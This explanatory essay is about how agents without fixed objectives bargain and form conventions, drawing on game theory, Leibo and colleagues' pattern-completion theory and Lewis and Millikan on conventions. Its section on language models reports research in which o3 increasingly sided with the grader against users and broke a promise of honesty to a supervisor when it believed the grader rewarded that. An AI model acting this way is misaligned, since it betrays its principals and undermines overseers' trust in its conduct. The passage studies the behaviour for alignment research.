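# How Norm-Following Agents Without Fixed Objectives Bargain and Coordinate

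## Goals, norms and the problem of reaching agreement

A norm-following agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses actions because they are appropriate to its role and situation, without a fixed objective. A shop assistant acts this way, at least for the moment, when charging the price on the tag because that is what shop assistants do. The usual contrast is with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their expected effect on an objective that stays the same across situations. The standard example is a trader who seeks the largest profit.

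Economists developed most bargaining theory with goal-directed agents in mind. In that theory, each party has interests, knows roughly how strong they are, and accepts or refuses offers accordingly. It is much less clear how well an agent without an objective would bargain.

### Two ways of deciding

In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, the organisation theorists March and Olsen (1998) distinguish two logics of action. Under the logic of consequences, an actor compares the likely consequences of each alternative and chooses the one that best serves its objectives, aware that everyone else is doing the same. Under the logic of appropriateness, an actor works out what kind of situation it is in and which of its identities applies, then does what the rules for that identity require. Those rules may or may not involve considering consequences. Olsen and March add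 in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) express each logic as a list of questions. A decision-maker using the consequential logic asks what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. One using the other logic asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person I am, and what a person like me does in a situation like this. The second list doesn't require a utility function, which assigns numerical values to outcomes and which the agent tries to maximise on average. On their account, even the first list need not come from a built-in drive to maximise, since someone may compare expected values because that is the proper way to behave in business.

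The two logics also differ in how an outsider can change what the actor does. March and Olsen observe that a consequential actor responds to incentives, while a rule-following actor responds to a new understanding of itself or the situation. To get a lower price from a profit-seeking seller, a buyer has to make accepting it more profitable than refusing. With a rule-following seller, it may be enough to establish that this is a sale between neighbours, and that neighbours don't haggle over ten dollars.

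People usually both calculate consequences and follow rules, and March and Olsen set out four views of how these two logics combine. The first is that the clearer logic prevails, so people calculate when their interests are clear and their duties vague, and follow rules when the reverse is true. The second is that one logic settles the large decision and the other fills in the details. The third is that parties enter a relationship for what they can get out of it, then with experience acquire identities and rules that replace calculation. The fourth is that each logic is a special case of the other, since rules can be seen as a way to save time and effort in negotiation, and calculation can be seen as the rule that applies to people in certain roles, such as investors and generals.

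On that last view, a single act is rarely enough evidence to tell which logic produced it. The shop assistant who charges the tag price may be following a rule or protecting a job.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

The seller of a used desk will accept no less than $60, and the buyer will pay no more than $100. These are their reservation prices, and the $40 between them is the surplus, the gain that a sale would create. At $70 the seller gains $10 and the buyer $30, while at $95 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5. Any price between the two limits leaves both better off than no sale.

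*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives a similar example of a house whose owner would take £50,000 and whose buyer would pay £70,000. It defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in co-operating but conflicting interests over exactly how. Bargaining can therefore go well or badly in two separate respects, efficiency and distribution. If the parties to the desk sale fall out, they waste the whole $40, and if they haggle for a month, they waste some of it. Distribution is how much of the $40 each party gets.

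Game theory studies choices like these, where one party's best move depends on what another party will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill, which only requires considering the rock and the slope, with kicking a person down it, which requires accounting for an opponent who sees the kick coming.

A game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player has to choose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a payoff is the player's evaluation of an outcome, which may be money, victory, or a feeling of guilt. A seller who would feel bad about taking $95 from a student therefore gets a smaller payoff from that sale than the money alone would give.

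A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the seller and the buyer each write a whole-dollar price on a slip of paper, and the sale goes through only if the prices match. If both write $70, neither can do better by writing something else, so $70 is an equilibrium. The same is true of every whole-dollar price from $60 to $100, so there are forty-one equilibria in which the desk is sold. A mismatch can also be an equilibrium. If the buyer writes $10 and the seller writes $500, there is no sale, but neither would gain by switching to the other's price. Checking for equilibrium therefore shows which outcomes are stable, but not which price the parties should write or whether they will make a sale.

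A second test is whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Trading at any of the forty-one prices is Pareto-optimal, since changing the price only shifts money from one side to the other, but failing to trade is not.

With these notions in hand it is possible to separate three problems that ordinary speech runs together under the name of "reaching agreement".

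In a coordination problem, the parties need to match their actions and don't disagree about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they miss each other. Their only problem is knowing where the other will go, which a phone call or a habit would solve.

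Now suppose the first diner prefers Luigi's and the second Fabio's, so that a meeting is worth 2 to the one who gets the favourite and 1 to the other. This is a bargaining problem, because both meetings are Pareto-optimal but the diners rank them differently. If they have no way to settle on a restaurant, they may choose at random. In one equilibrium, each goes to the favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet at Luigi's with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at Fabio's with the same probability, so each can expect 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3. That is less than the 1 either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. If both instead obey a single coin toss, each can expect 3/2. The coin toss is a simple example of a bargaining norm, a shared rule for choosing among possible agreements, and it helps only if both diners accept it.

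There is no sharp line between these two problems, and philosophers often call a case with a partial conflict of interest an "impure" coordination problem. The important difference is how much the parties' gains depend on which agreement they reach. For the desk they depend on it a great deal, since the seller's gain can be anything from nothing to $40. March and Olsen cite a suggestion by Garrett and Weingast that norms and identities matter more when the rival agreements divide the gains in similar ways and the parties are about equally powerful. If that is right, norms will help diners coordinate more easily than they will help a buyer and seller agree on the price of a desk.

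Bargaining theory predicts what price goal-directed parties will agree on, based largely on how patient they are. In Muthoo's house sale, an owner and a buyer who are equally impatient will probably split the £20,000 surplus evenly and settle at £60,000, whereas a buyer desperate for somewhere to live may end up paying £69,000. Patience may not affect a norm-following agent in the same way. A seller who splits the difference because fair dealers do so will name $80 for the desk whether or not the buyer is in a hurry.

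The prisoner's dilemma is a different problem, because the parties may know which outcome they would both prefer and still fail to reach it. In the original story, a prosecutor separates two accomplices and invites each to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that an ordinary swap can have the same structure, as when two people each want the other's cap and must each decide whether to hand over their own.

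So can the desk. Suppose the parties have agreed on $80 but live in different towns, and each must send off the money or the desk before learning what the other has done. Nobody will enforce the deal, and each cares only about the goods and the cash. Measured in dollars against no sale, the results are these:

| | Buyer sends the $80 | Buyer keeps the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends the desk | Seller +20, buyer +20 | Seller −60, buyer +100 |
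| Seller keeps the desk | Seller +80, buyer −80 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |

The seller is $60 better off keeping the desk, and the buyer is $80 better off keeping the money, regardless of what the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual default, in which both keep what they have. This is not Pareto-optimal, because each would gain $20 if they both went through with the trade.

A seller who ships the desk because sellers ship what they have sold never runs this calculation. Such a seller gains $20 if the buyer is of the same sort, but loses the desk without being paid if the buyer does calculate. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri assigns conventions to coordination problems and reserves social norms for harder situations that combine a conflict of interest with a possible joint gain. Haggling over the desk and delivering it both fit that description.

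### What counts as a good deal

All of this depends on payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences, and without preferences the payoff table can't be filled in. It is therefore unclear in what sense a deal can be good or bad for a norm-following agent that has no objective.

One could still try to fill the cells by counting guilt as part of the payoff. The seller's reluctance to cheat would then be a large negative number next to "keeps the desk", and the norm-following agent would be a goal-directed agent with scruples. Leibo and colleagues object that the theorist has to supply such numbers from outside, that the evidence seldom fixes them, and that a small change in their order can overturn the result. The objection has some force, because choosing a number afterwards to fit whatever the seller did doesn't explain why the seller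 did it. But it doesn't rule out such numbers, which may well exist for some agents.

An agent without a fixed objective can still have a reservation price, but its payoff from a deal is harder to establish. An agent selling the desk may turn down $55 because the owner said not to go below $60, or because dealers do not sell below cost. The least it will accept is then $60, and the difference between that and the buyer's $100 can still be calculated. But the refusal is no longer evidence that the agent itself is $20 better off selling at $80. Someone else may be, so judging the gain requires a standard from outside the agent, and three are available.

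The first is the interests of the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If the owner of the desk would be content with $60 and cares only about money, a sale at $62 is a poor result and a sale at $95 a good one, however the agent reached it. The law applies this standard to estate agents, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) identifies it in the usual statement of the AI alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to do what its principal intends. The standard cannot be used to judge an agent that acts for nobody, and it is unclear how to apply it when the principal's wishes conflict.

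Leibo and colleagues prefer to judge an agent by the standards of the community in which it acts. They argue that societies hold together despite disagreements over aims that talking cannot resolve, because their members share ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a common sense of appropriate conduct. By this measure, a seller who raises the price after learning that the buyer's old desk has just collapsed may have done badly by selling at $95 and would have done well by selling at $75. The weakness of this measure is that communities differ and some uphold bad standards, as Leibo and colleagues concede.

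An outside observer can also ignore both the principal and the community and count the money or resources each party holds before and after. This count is easy to check and requires no theory of anyone's mind, but it misdescribes a lot of sensible behaviour. For example, someone who gives a friend a $60 desk counts as $60 poorer but may not have made a mistake.

The verdicts can differ on a single sale. Suppose the agent promised the desk to a neighbour yesterday for $65, a stranger offers $75 today, and the agent keeps its word. The community approves. An owner who wanted the most money has lost $10, but an owner who must keep living next door to the buyer may be grateful. The observer records $10 less for the seller, but cannot tell whether the two sides together gained or lost without knowing what the desk is worth to the neighbour and to the stranger. Reporting that a norm-following agent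 bargained well is therefore not very informative without naming the standard used, and success by one standard is no evidence of success by another.

Three questions about such agents remain, and the desk sale illustrates each. The first is whether they can reach agreements at all. An agent that is not motivated by the $40 surplus needs some other reason to close the sale, and its norms may or may not provide one.

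Norm-following agents may not be able to settle conflicts between their norms. Suppose a seller believes second-hand furniture should go for half its price when new, which is $90 for a particular desk, while the buyer believes decent people split the difference and offers $80. Judged by gains alone, either price would be better for both of them than no sale. But both rules are defensible, and neither contains an instruction to give way to the other.

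Can norm-following agents avoid exploitation, where another agent gains at their expense by predicting their decisions? Suppose a seller always asks $100 and then splits the difference with the buyer's opening offer. A buyer who opens at $60 will pay $80, but one who knows the seller's habit can open at $20 and pay $60.

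## What an agent without a fixed objective is

March and Olsen listed the questions an agent asks to decide what is appropriate, but they did not describe a process for answering them. Without one, nobody can work out what a norm-following agent would do in a new case. Leibo and colleagues propose a process in which a person is modeled as if the brain contained a large language model, a network that has learned from a vast amount of human text and can continue almost any passage plausibly. The person predicts what someone like them would do next, and then does it.

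### An actor that completes patterns

In this model the network works on a text called the global workspace, which holds whatever the actor currently has in mind. The text starts with an observation. The network repeatedly reads the text and adds a line, until the line it adds is an action. Some lines answer questions that the actor asks itself. Others are entries that the actor copies from its memory of past episodes, choosing the one that best matches the text so far. In the final step, called the policy, the actor answers one more question, "What does this person do next?" The finished episode then goes into memory, where it can affect later decisions.

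Let o be the observation and z₁ to z_K the lines that follow it. If a line z_k does not come from memory, the network p draws it from the probabilities p(z_k | o, z₁, …, z_(k−1)). The network then draws the action a from p(a | o, z₁, …, z_K). The actor never has to assign values to outcomes and pick the one with the highest value.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on the table. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers her friend Bob asking her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect. It would also affect more of her choices, because she would recall it in most situations involving apples, while Bob's request matters only at this table. If the banana were replaced with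 a plate, Alice would not eat the plate, even with no memory of being told not to, because the network already contains that common sense. If she first asks herself when her next meal is, and the answer is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

Leibo and colleagues agree that people have preferences, and "Alice likes to eat apples" may be what an economist would call one. But they treat preferences as something to be explained, not as the starting point for explaining behavior. The network infers the statement about apples from Alice's past and her surroundings. That statement is one of several influences in the workspace, and there is no fixed rate for trading it off against Bob's request.

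Norms in the model can be explicit or implicit. An explicit norm is a rule that people can put into words, such as a law or a proverb. It is stored in memory and affects a decision only when the agent recalls it. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and works without recall. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually win when the two conflict, because argument does little to change them.

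A decision logic, in their terms, is a series of questions the agent asks itself, with each answer added to the text for the next question. They call the logic of consequences Logic A and the logic of appropriateness Logic B. Suppose a dealer has a $75 offer for the desk, and its owner will take no less than $60.

Under Logic A, the dealer compares the expected value of each option. Accepting brings the owner $15 above the minimum. Holding out for $90 would bring $30 above the minimum, but the dealer estimates a 60% chance that this buyer will pay that much, and otherwise there is no sale. Holding out is therefore worth 0.6 × $30 = $18, more than the $15 from accepting, so the dealer holds out.

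Under Logic B, the dealer might answer the questions about situation, identity and conduct as follows: a neighbour wants a used desk, the dealer has traded on this street for years, and such a dealer takes a reasonable offer. So the dealer accepts the $75.

The same network produces both decisions, and only the questions differ. Leibo and colleagues use the questions to describe how information comes together, and do not claim that people literally talk to themselves. They also don't treat either logic as built in. Which one an actor uses is another pattern that the network completes, so a dealer just out of business school may apply Logic A to an offer that an older colleague would settle by habit.

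### Goals as text and rationality as a norm

An agent of this kind can still pursue a goal. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, the workspace contains a statement that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, followed by the opening of a sentence about the most effective action to take. A network trained on business writing will complete that sentence with something likely to raise profits. The goal shapes the action as Bob's request did, by being part of the text. If the next situation puts different text in the workspace, the agent stops pursuing profit, and nothing inside it resists the change.

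They conclude from this that rational choice is itself a norm. Economists and engineers learn to list options, estimate consequences and compare expected values, and their colleagues disapprove when they don't. Journals reject economics papers that violate the axioms of expected utility. A manager who decides without a defensible cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally. In those settings, calculation is what a person in that role does, and with enough practice it becomes automatic.

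They support this with a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania by Harris and colleagues. The bows work well enough to supply most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Yet expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in the design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can be very effective without working out the consequences of each choice, but weaker evidence that they can do so without goals, since a bow maker presumably wants a bow that kills game and follows tradition in how to make one. Generations of hunters may also have discarded designs that failed, in which case the tradition contains the results of a search that no living maker carried out.

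Leibo and colleagues also argue that if their theory and rational-choice theories explain the same facts, theirs should be preferred because it makes fewer assumptions. Rational-choice theories assume that people have a mechanism for maximising utility and that the theorist can supply a utility function for each context. Their own theory assumes only pattern completion, which can produce calculating behaviour when the context calls for it.

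### Three grades of having no objective

"No fixed objective" can describe three kinds of agent. The first has a goal and limits on how it may pursue it, the second takes on and drops goals as its role changes, and the third has no goal even while it is acting. Only the second and third are norm-following agents in the strict sense, because the first is still goal-directed, however scrupulous it may be.

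All three agents might charge the same price for the same desk on an ordinary day, but they behave differently when the norms don't cover a situation or an agent's role changes. Suppose the agent with a limited goal wants to get the most money for the desk's owner, and the agent with role-dependent goals wants that only while it is selling.

| | The norms are silent about a small crack | The owner withdraws the desk from sale | A buyer of another desk hires the agent |
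|---|---|---|---|
| Goal limited by norms | Keeps quiet if that raises the price | Looks for another way to make the owner money | Takes the job only if it helps the owner |
| Goals that depend on the role | Considers what a dealer after a good price would do | Stops | Tries to get that buyer a low price |
| No goal | Does whatever dealers usually do about cracks | Stops | Does whatever buyers' advisers usually do |

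Bicchieri's account of norms belongs in the first row. In *The Grammar of Society*, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to. They therefore have preferences, and once their expectations are settled, one can write down a utility function that includes a penalty for breaking the norm. But the limit on their conduct shifts with their expectations. A dealer who learns that every other dealer hides cracks has, on her account, less reason to point them out. Bicchieri also allows that people often follow norms by habit, without deliberating, so the utility function may reconstruct what they do without describing how they think.

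Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose something closer to the middle row in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that developers should align AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of a user, a company or humanity as a whole. The people whom a system affects should negotiate those standards. Such an assistant can take up one user's goals in the morning and another's in the afternoon. But the proposal concerns the standards a system should meet, and an agent with a fixed goal of its own could meet them for as long as doing so served that goal.

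The theory of Leibo and colleagues covers the second and third rows, and it can also describe agents very close to the first. If an agent retrieves the same goal from memory in every situation, or training has built that goal into its network's weights, it will pursue the goal everywhere, and others will find it hard to tell from a goal-directed agent. An objective can therefore be more or less fixed, depending on how many changes of situation it persists through.

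### Whether everything maximises something

There is a well-known argument that every agent has a utility function. A history is a complete record of what an agent observes and does. The utility function gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent always obtains the value 1, the highest available, so it maximises utility. This construction works for Alice, for a shop assistant who charges the price on the tag, and for a thermostat.

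The construction is valid, but it predicts nothing, because to fill in the function's values a theorist must already know what the agent would do in every situation. By contrast, the hypothesis that a seller wants as much money as possible for the owner makes testable predictions about sales that nobody has observed. If it is true, the seller will prefer $95 to $75, will respond to a higher bid, and will break a promise to a neighbour if the extra money outweighs the loss of future trade.

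A fixed objective, in the useful sense, can be stated without listing the agent's choices and still predicts those choices when circumstances change. Every agent maximises something if the objective is allowed to be just a list of its choices. It remains an open question which agents have a fixed objective in the useful sense.

The all-purpose function also doesn't account for how often an agent makes each choice. Suppose Alice eats the apple nine times in ten and the banana once. A function over histories can rank the two equally high, but then any mix of them has the same average value, including eating the banana every time. The nine-to-one split is therefore consistent with the function, but it is explained by the network's probabilities.

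Leibo and colleagues answer a more modest version of the objection. Economists who speak of revealed preference, and computer scientists who use a related method called inverse reinforcement learning, infer a utility function from what an agent has been seen to choose. This works only if the function stays the same over time. Someone who listens to rock one year and electronic music the next has changed, and on their account a different set of memories now produces a different completion. The reply has force, but an economist can answer it by finding a deeper preference that did not change, such as a taste for novelty. That answer deserves a hearing if it predicts what the person will listen to next. If it merely adds the date to the function, so that the person prefers rock in one year and electronic music in the other, it is the empty construction again. (Whether an agent without a stable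 utility function must fall victim to a money pump is a separate matter.)

A similar complaint applies to Leibo and colleagues themselves. A network that has absorbed a whole culture can continue a text in countless ways, and a theory compatible with any behaviour explains none. Two of their own examples show the problem. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, and it takes a longer chain of reasoning to reach the right answer, 5 cents. In the second, from experiments by Kahan and colleagues, people looked at figures on whether a gun ban had reduced crime, and those who were good with numbers could be better at explaining away a result that offended their politics. So a longer chain of reasoning leads to the right answer in the first case but can lead away from it in the second. Pattern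 completion is compatible with both outcomes, and we can't predict from the theory alone which one to expect.

The best way to keep the theory testable is to choose a network before looking at the behaviour. A particular network gives specific probabilities for a given text, and those can turn out to be wrong. Leibo and colleagues also limit the explanations available to them by assuming that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same network for customary situations, so that differences between these adults come mainly from their memories. A researcher can then edit a simulated actor's memories and predict how its conduct will change. Their formal definition of a convention relies on this kind of test. The theory also predicts that, in human subjects, rehearsing a string of digits will interfere with explicit rules, which need a long chain of thought, but leave implicit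 norms mostly intact.

This defence works better for particular models than for the argument from parsimony. Leibo and colleagues consider their theory simpler because it needs one mechanism where rival theories need two. But a utility function for the desk sale is a short list of numbers, while a language model has billions of weights, along with a memory and a set of questions that the modeller has to choose. Which theory is simpler therefore depends on what one counts. Their theory still coherently describes an agent that acts sensibly, and can pursue goals, without a fixed objective behind its choices, but whether any actual agent fits that description is an empirical question.

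### Which grade fits language models

Language models are the obvious candidates for agents without a fixed objective, since the theory's central mechanism comes from them. A model will argue for a high price when its instructions make it the seller and a low one when they make it the buyer, as one would expect of an agent whose goals depend on its role. In the longer version of their theory, from 2024, Leibo and colleagues added that the most powerful AI systems had all learned by imitating human language rather than by reinforcement learning.

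That premise is out of date. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in making a language model, and developers are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for it, according to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026). In this stage, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

An agent can learn from rewards without coming to want them. A shop assistant whose manager praises courtesy may become courteous. Another may learn to do whatever the manager praises, and will stop being courteous on hearing that the manager now cares about speed. The two behave alike until their beliefs about the manager change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the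 degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one of two equivalent coding styles and users prefer the other. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what graders and users like but never how models behave, so a copy cannot simply imitate what it has read. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style. They gave the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that adopts the grader's style might otherwise only be inferring that users want it too. As a check, they applied the method to three models they had trained to please a known party, and on short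 Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

The main subject was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at several stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

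One test made a model choose between a norm and its task. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and 9% of the time if they described the reverse. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone, because reading so much about honesty seems to have made the models more honest overall.

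This counts against treating such a model as a pure norm-follower, because when a promise to a supervisor conflicted with what the late version believed the grader would reward, it mostly did what it thought would be rewarded. Keeping such a promise is about as clear a norm as an assistant's role contains, and in the documents the developer's leadership supports it. Norm-following agents also respond to approval, and an agent that changes its conduct on learning what others approve of may be doing what its norms require. Satisfying graders could even be the norm for a model in training, a reading the pattern-completion theory allows. But if an agent tries to satisfy the grader whatever its task and whatever it has promised, then for anyone who has to deal with it, it has an objective.

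Work by Soubki and colleagues helps explain why this might happen. They show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how traits that nobody rewards directly become more or less common during reinforcement learning. In the equation's simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In training, reward replaces reproductive success.

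Suppose that in 10% of its attempts, a model reasons about what the grader wants, and that these attempts score 1.2 on average while the rest score 1.0. The covariance between this habit and the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average score is 1.02. If training reweights attempts in proportion to their scores, the habit's share rises by 0.018/1.02, from 10% to about 11.8%. After twenty rounds with the same advantage, it reaches about 81%, although no one set out to reward the habit. Actual training is less regular, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the changes in the language models they trained.

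The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from a developer's own training. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning partly predicted how common it was afterwards, but the developers predicted this better when they also considered the behaviour's advantage under the reward. They used such predictions to suppress habits they disliked, such as needless formatting, so the same mechanism can also remove a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of harmful traits.

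Such pressures are likely to favor reward-seeking, because the habit of working out what a grader will reward helps on any graded task, while knowledge of one program's tests helps little with the next. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the habit for this reason. If they are right, the norms a model has learned from human text are only a starting point, and training will weaken them wherever breaking them scores better.

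None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of training, but one failed replication on a different model is not enough to tell which. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* presents reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The same model might follow its sense of what users like in ordinary conversation and think about graders when it writes code.

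The middle description, an agent whose goals last only as long as its role, therefore fits current language models best, though concern for the grader may persist when the role changes. How much that matters in a negotiation depends on what the model expects the grader to reward. A model told to be candid while selling the desk might mention the crack if it expects to be scored on honesty, but not if it expects to be scored on the price.

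## Conventions and coordination by precedent

Two agents that each do what is appropriate can still fail to coordinate. When two cars meet on a narrow road, the drivers can both keep right or both keep left, but they have to make the same choice without time to discuss it. Strangers manage this because they share a convention. Philosophers disagree about whether people need preferences to have a convention, and the answer matters for agents that may have no stable preferences.

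### Lewis's definition

Most of the debate starts from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis's central example, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it, is a matching game like that of the two diners who only want to end up at the same restaurant. A convention is a lasting solution to a problem of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the full definition. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, every time the situation comes up:

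1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each of them expects the others to follow it.
3. They rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but one conform to R, everyone prefers that the last person conform too.
5. There is another regularity, R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer to see everyone follow if all but one already did.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. (Lewis's final version tolerates occasional exceptions.)

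Driving on the right in the United States clearly meets the definition of a convention. Drivers keep right, expect others to do so, and want to avoid collisions. If all but one keep right, everyone, including the remaining driver, wants that driver to keep right too. Keeping left would have worked just as well. The fourth clause of the definition requires more than a Nash equilibrium, because it also requires that nobody wants anyone else to act differently.

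The last three clauses are all about preferences. A driver who keeps right because that is what drivers here do, and who has no ranking of the possible outcomes, is therefore not party to the convention under Lewis's definition, even though an observer would see nothing unusual. Such a driver may be unrealistic, since drivers would rather not crash, but other customs don't come with such an obvious preference. Davis points out that we usually don't care how other people dress, although fashion is full of conventions. Other critics object to the definition's conformity and knowledge requirements. Gilbert describes a social circle where sending a thank-you note after dinner remains the convention although few people still do it. Burge imagines an isolated society whose language is conventional even though its members believe that no other language is possible.

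Lewis's explanation of how a convention starts draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. For Lewis, a population first hits on a solution by chance, by agreement or because it stands out, and each success then makes the same solution more conspicuous the next time. (Haggling has focal points too, such as the midpoint between two offers.)

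Gilbert objects that noticing the conspicuous option gives nobody a reason to choose it, since choosing it only helps if the other person does too. This is a serious problem for an agent that acts on forecasts of what others will do, but a norm-following agent may escape it. If it asks what a person does when meeting a friend in New York without an agreed place, and Grand Central comes to mind, it goes there, though whether it finds the friend depends on whether the friend thought of the same place.

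### Conventions without preferences

Ruth Millikan's account of convention does not refer to preferences. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, a convention is something that people reproduce and that spreads partly through the weight of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. It need not be generally followed or have a rational basis. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, an act reproduces earlier acts if its form would have been different had theirs been different. People also hand down skills by copying, but the form of a skill depends on what works. An act with a function is conventional only if a different act, had it spread as widely, would have served the same function.

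Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test for simulated actors. A researcher finds the actor's memories of someone doing *a* in a given situation and rewrites a fraction *f* of them so that the person did something else, *a′*. The actor is convention-sensitive if rewriting all of them (*f* = 1) makes *a* less probable and *a′* more probable. A stricter version, tied to a context, also requires the probability of *a′* to rise steadily with *f*. The two actions must differ enough in meaning that swapping one description for the other noticeably changes how the actor's network continues a text.

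Suppose a driver remembers meeting a hundred oncoming cars and keeping right each time, and now keeps right with probability 0.99. If a researcher edits fifty of the memories to show drivers keeping left, the probability falls to 0.6. If the researcher edits all hundred, it falls to 0.05. This driver is convention-sensitive. A driver whose probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 also strictly meets the definition, because it specifies the direction of the change but not its minimum size.

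The memory-editing test can miss the influence of precedent because long practice moves a custom from memory into the network's weights. A driver with thirty years' experience might keep right despite the edited memories, even though the habit came from precedent, just as a beginner's does. To show that origin, the researcher would have to retrain the network on roads with a different convention.

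The test also does not separate norm-following agents from goal-directed ones. A driver whose only aim is to avoid collisions will also move to the left after "remembering" that everyone else drives there. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the precedents fixed and change the stakes. On an empty road with a clear view for a mile, the goal-directed driver may cut the corner, while the driver who follows precedent stays on the right.

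The two accounts differ more sharply on pointless rituals. Millikan's example is wearing white for tennis, which is conventional in many circles where nobody cares whether you do it. This isn't a convention on Lewis's definition, because when all the other players wear white, they have no preference about whether the last one does. Millikan counts it as a convention because players copy earlier players and would have worn blue if those players had. A defender of Lewis could say that the players slightly prefer uniformity, but that preference explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that they all wear white. Millikan's account fits the ritual better, and it also covers driving, including the driver who learned to keep right only to avoid collisions and never thought of it as a convention.

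Relatives might disapprove of someone who wore red instead of black to a funeral, while the convention of wearing white for tennis may have no such sanction behind it. For Millikan, sanctions often reinforce a convention but don't make it one. Leibo and colleagues use sanctions to define norms. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm when a convention among strangers at large is to approve of it or to disapprove of the alternative. A sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more probable. Suppose a young man would wear a grey hoodie to a funeral with probability 0.6 and a dark suit with probability 0.4. He then overhears an aunt complaining about a hoodie at someone else's funeral, and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. The remark is a sanction even though nobody has punished him, and it affects his choice by becoming part of the text that his network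 continues.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a punishment is a number that lowers the value of an action for the agent that receives it. Leibo and colleagues think their version better explains how people learn norms from gossip about third parties, such as a remark to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. Their version does explain this, but so does a simpler one, in which the young man overhears the aunt and works out that she would scold him too. The two explanations make different predictions only when the listener has nothing to fear from anyone.

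### A signal that gives each driver a part

On a narrow road, both drivers have to do the same thing, but at a crossing one must go while the other waits. Suppose each driver gets 1 for going first, 0 for waiting, and −9 for a collision. In each cell, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

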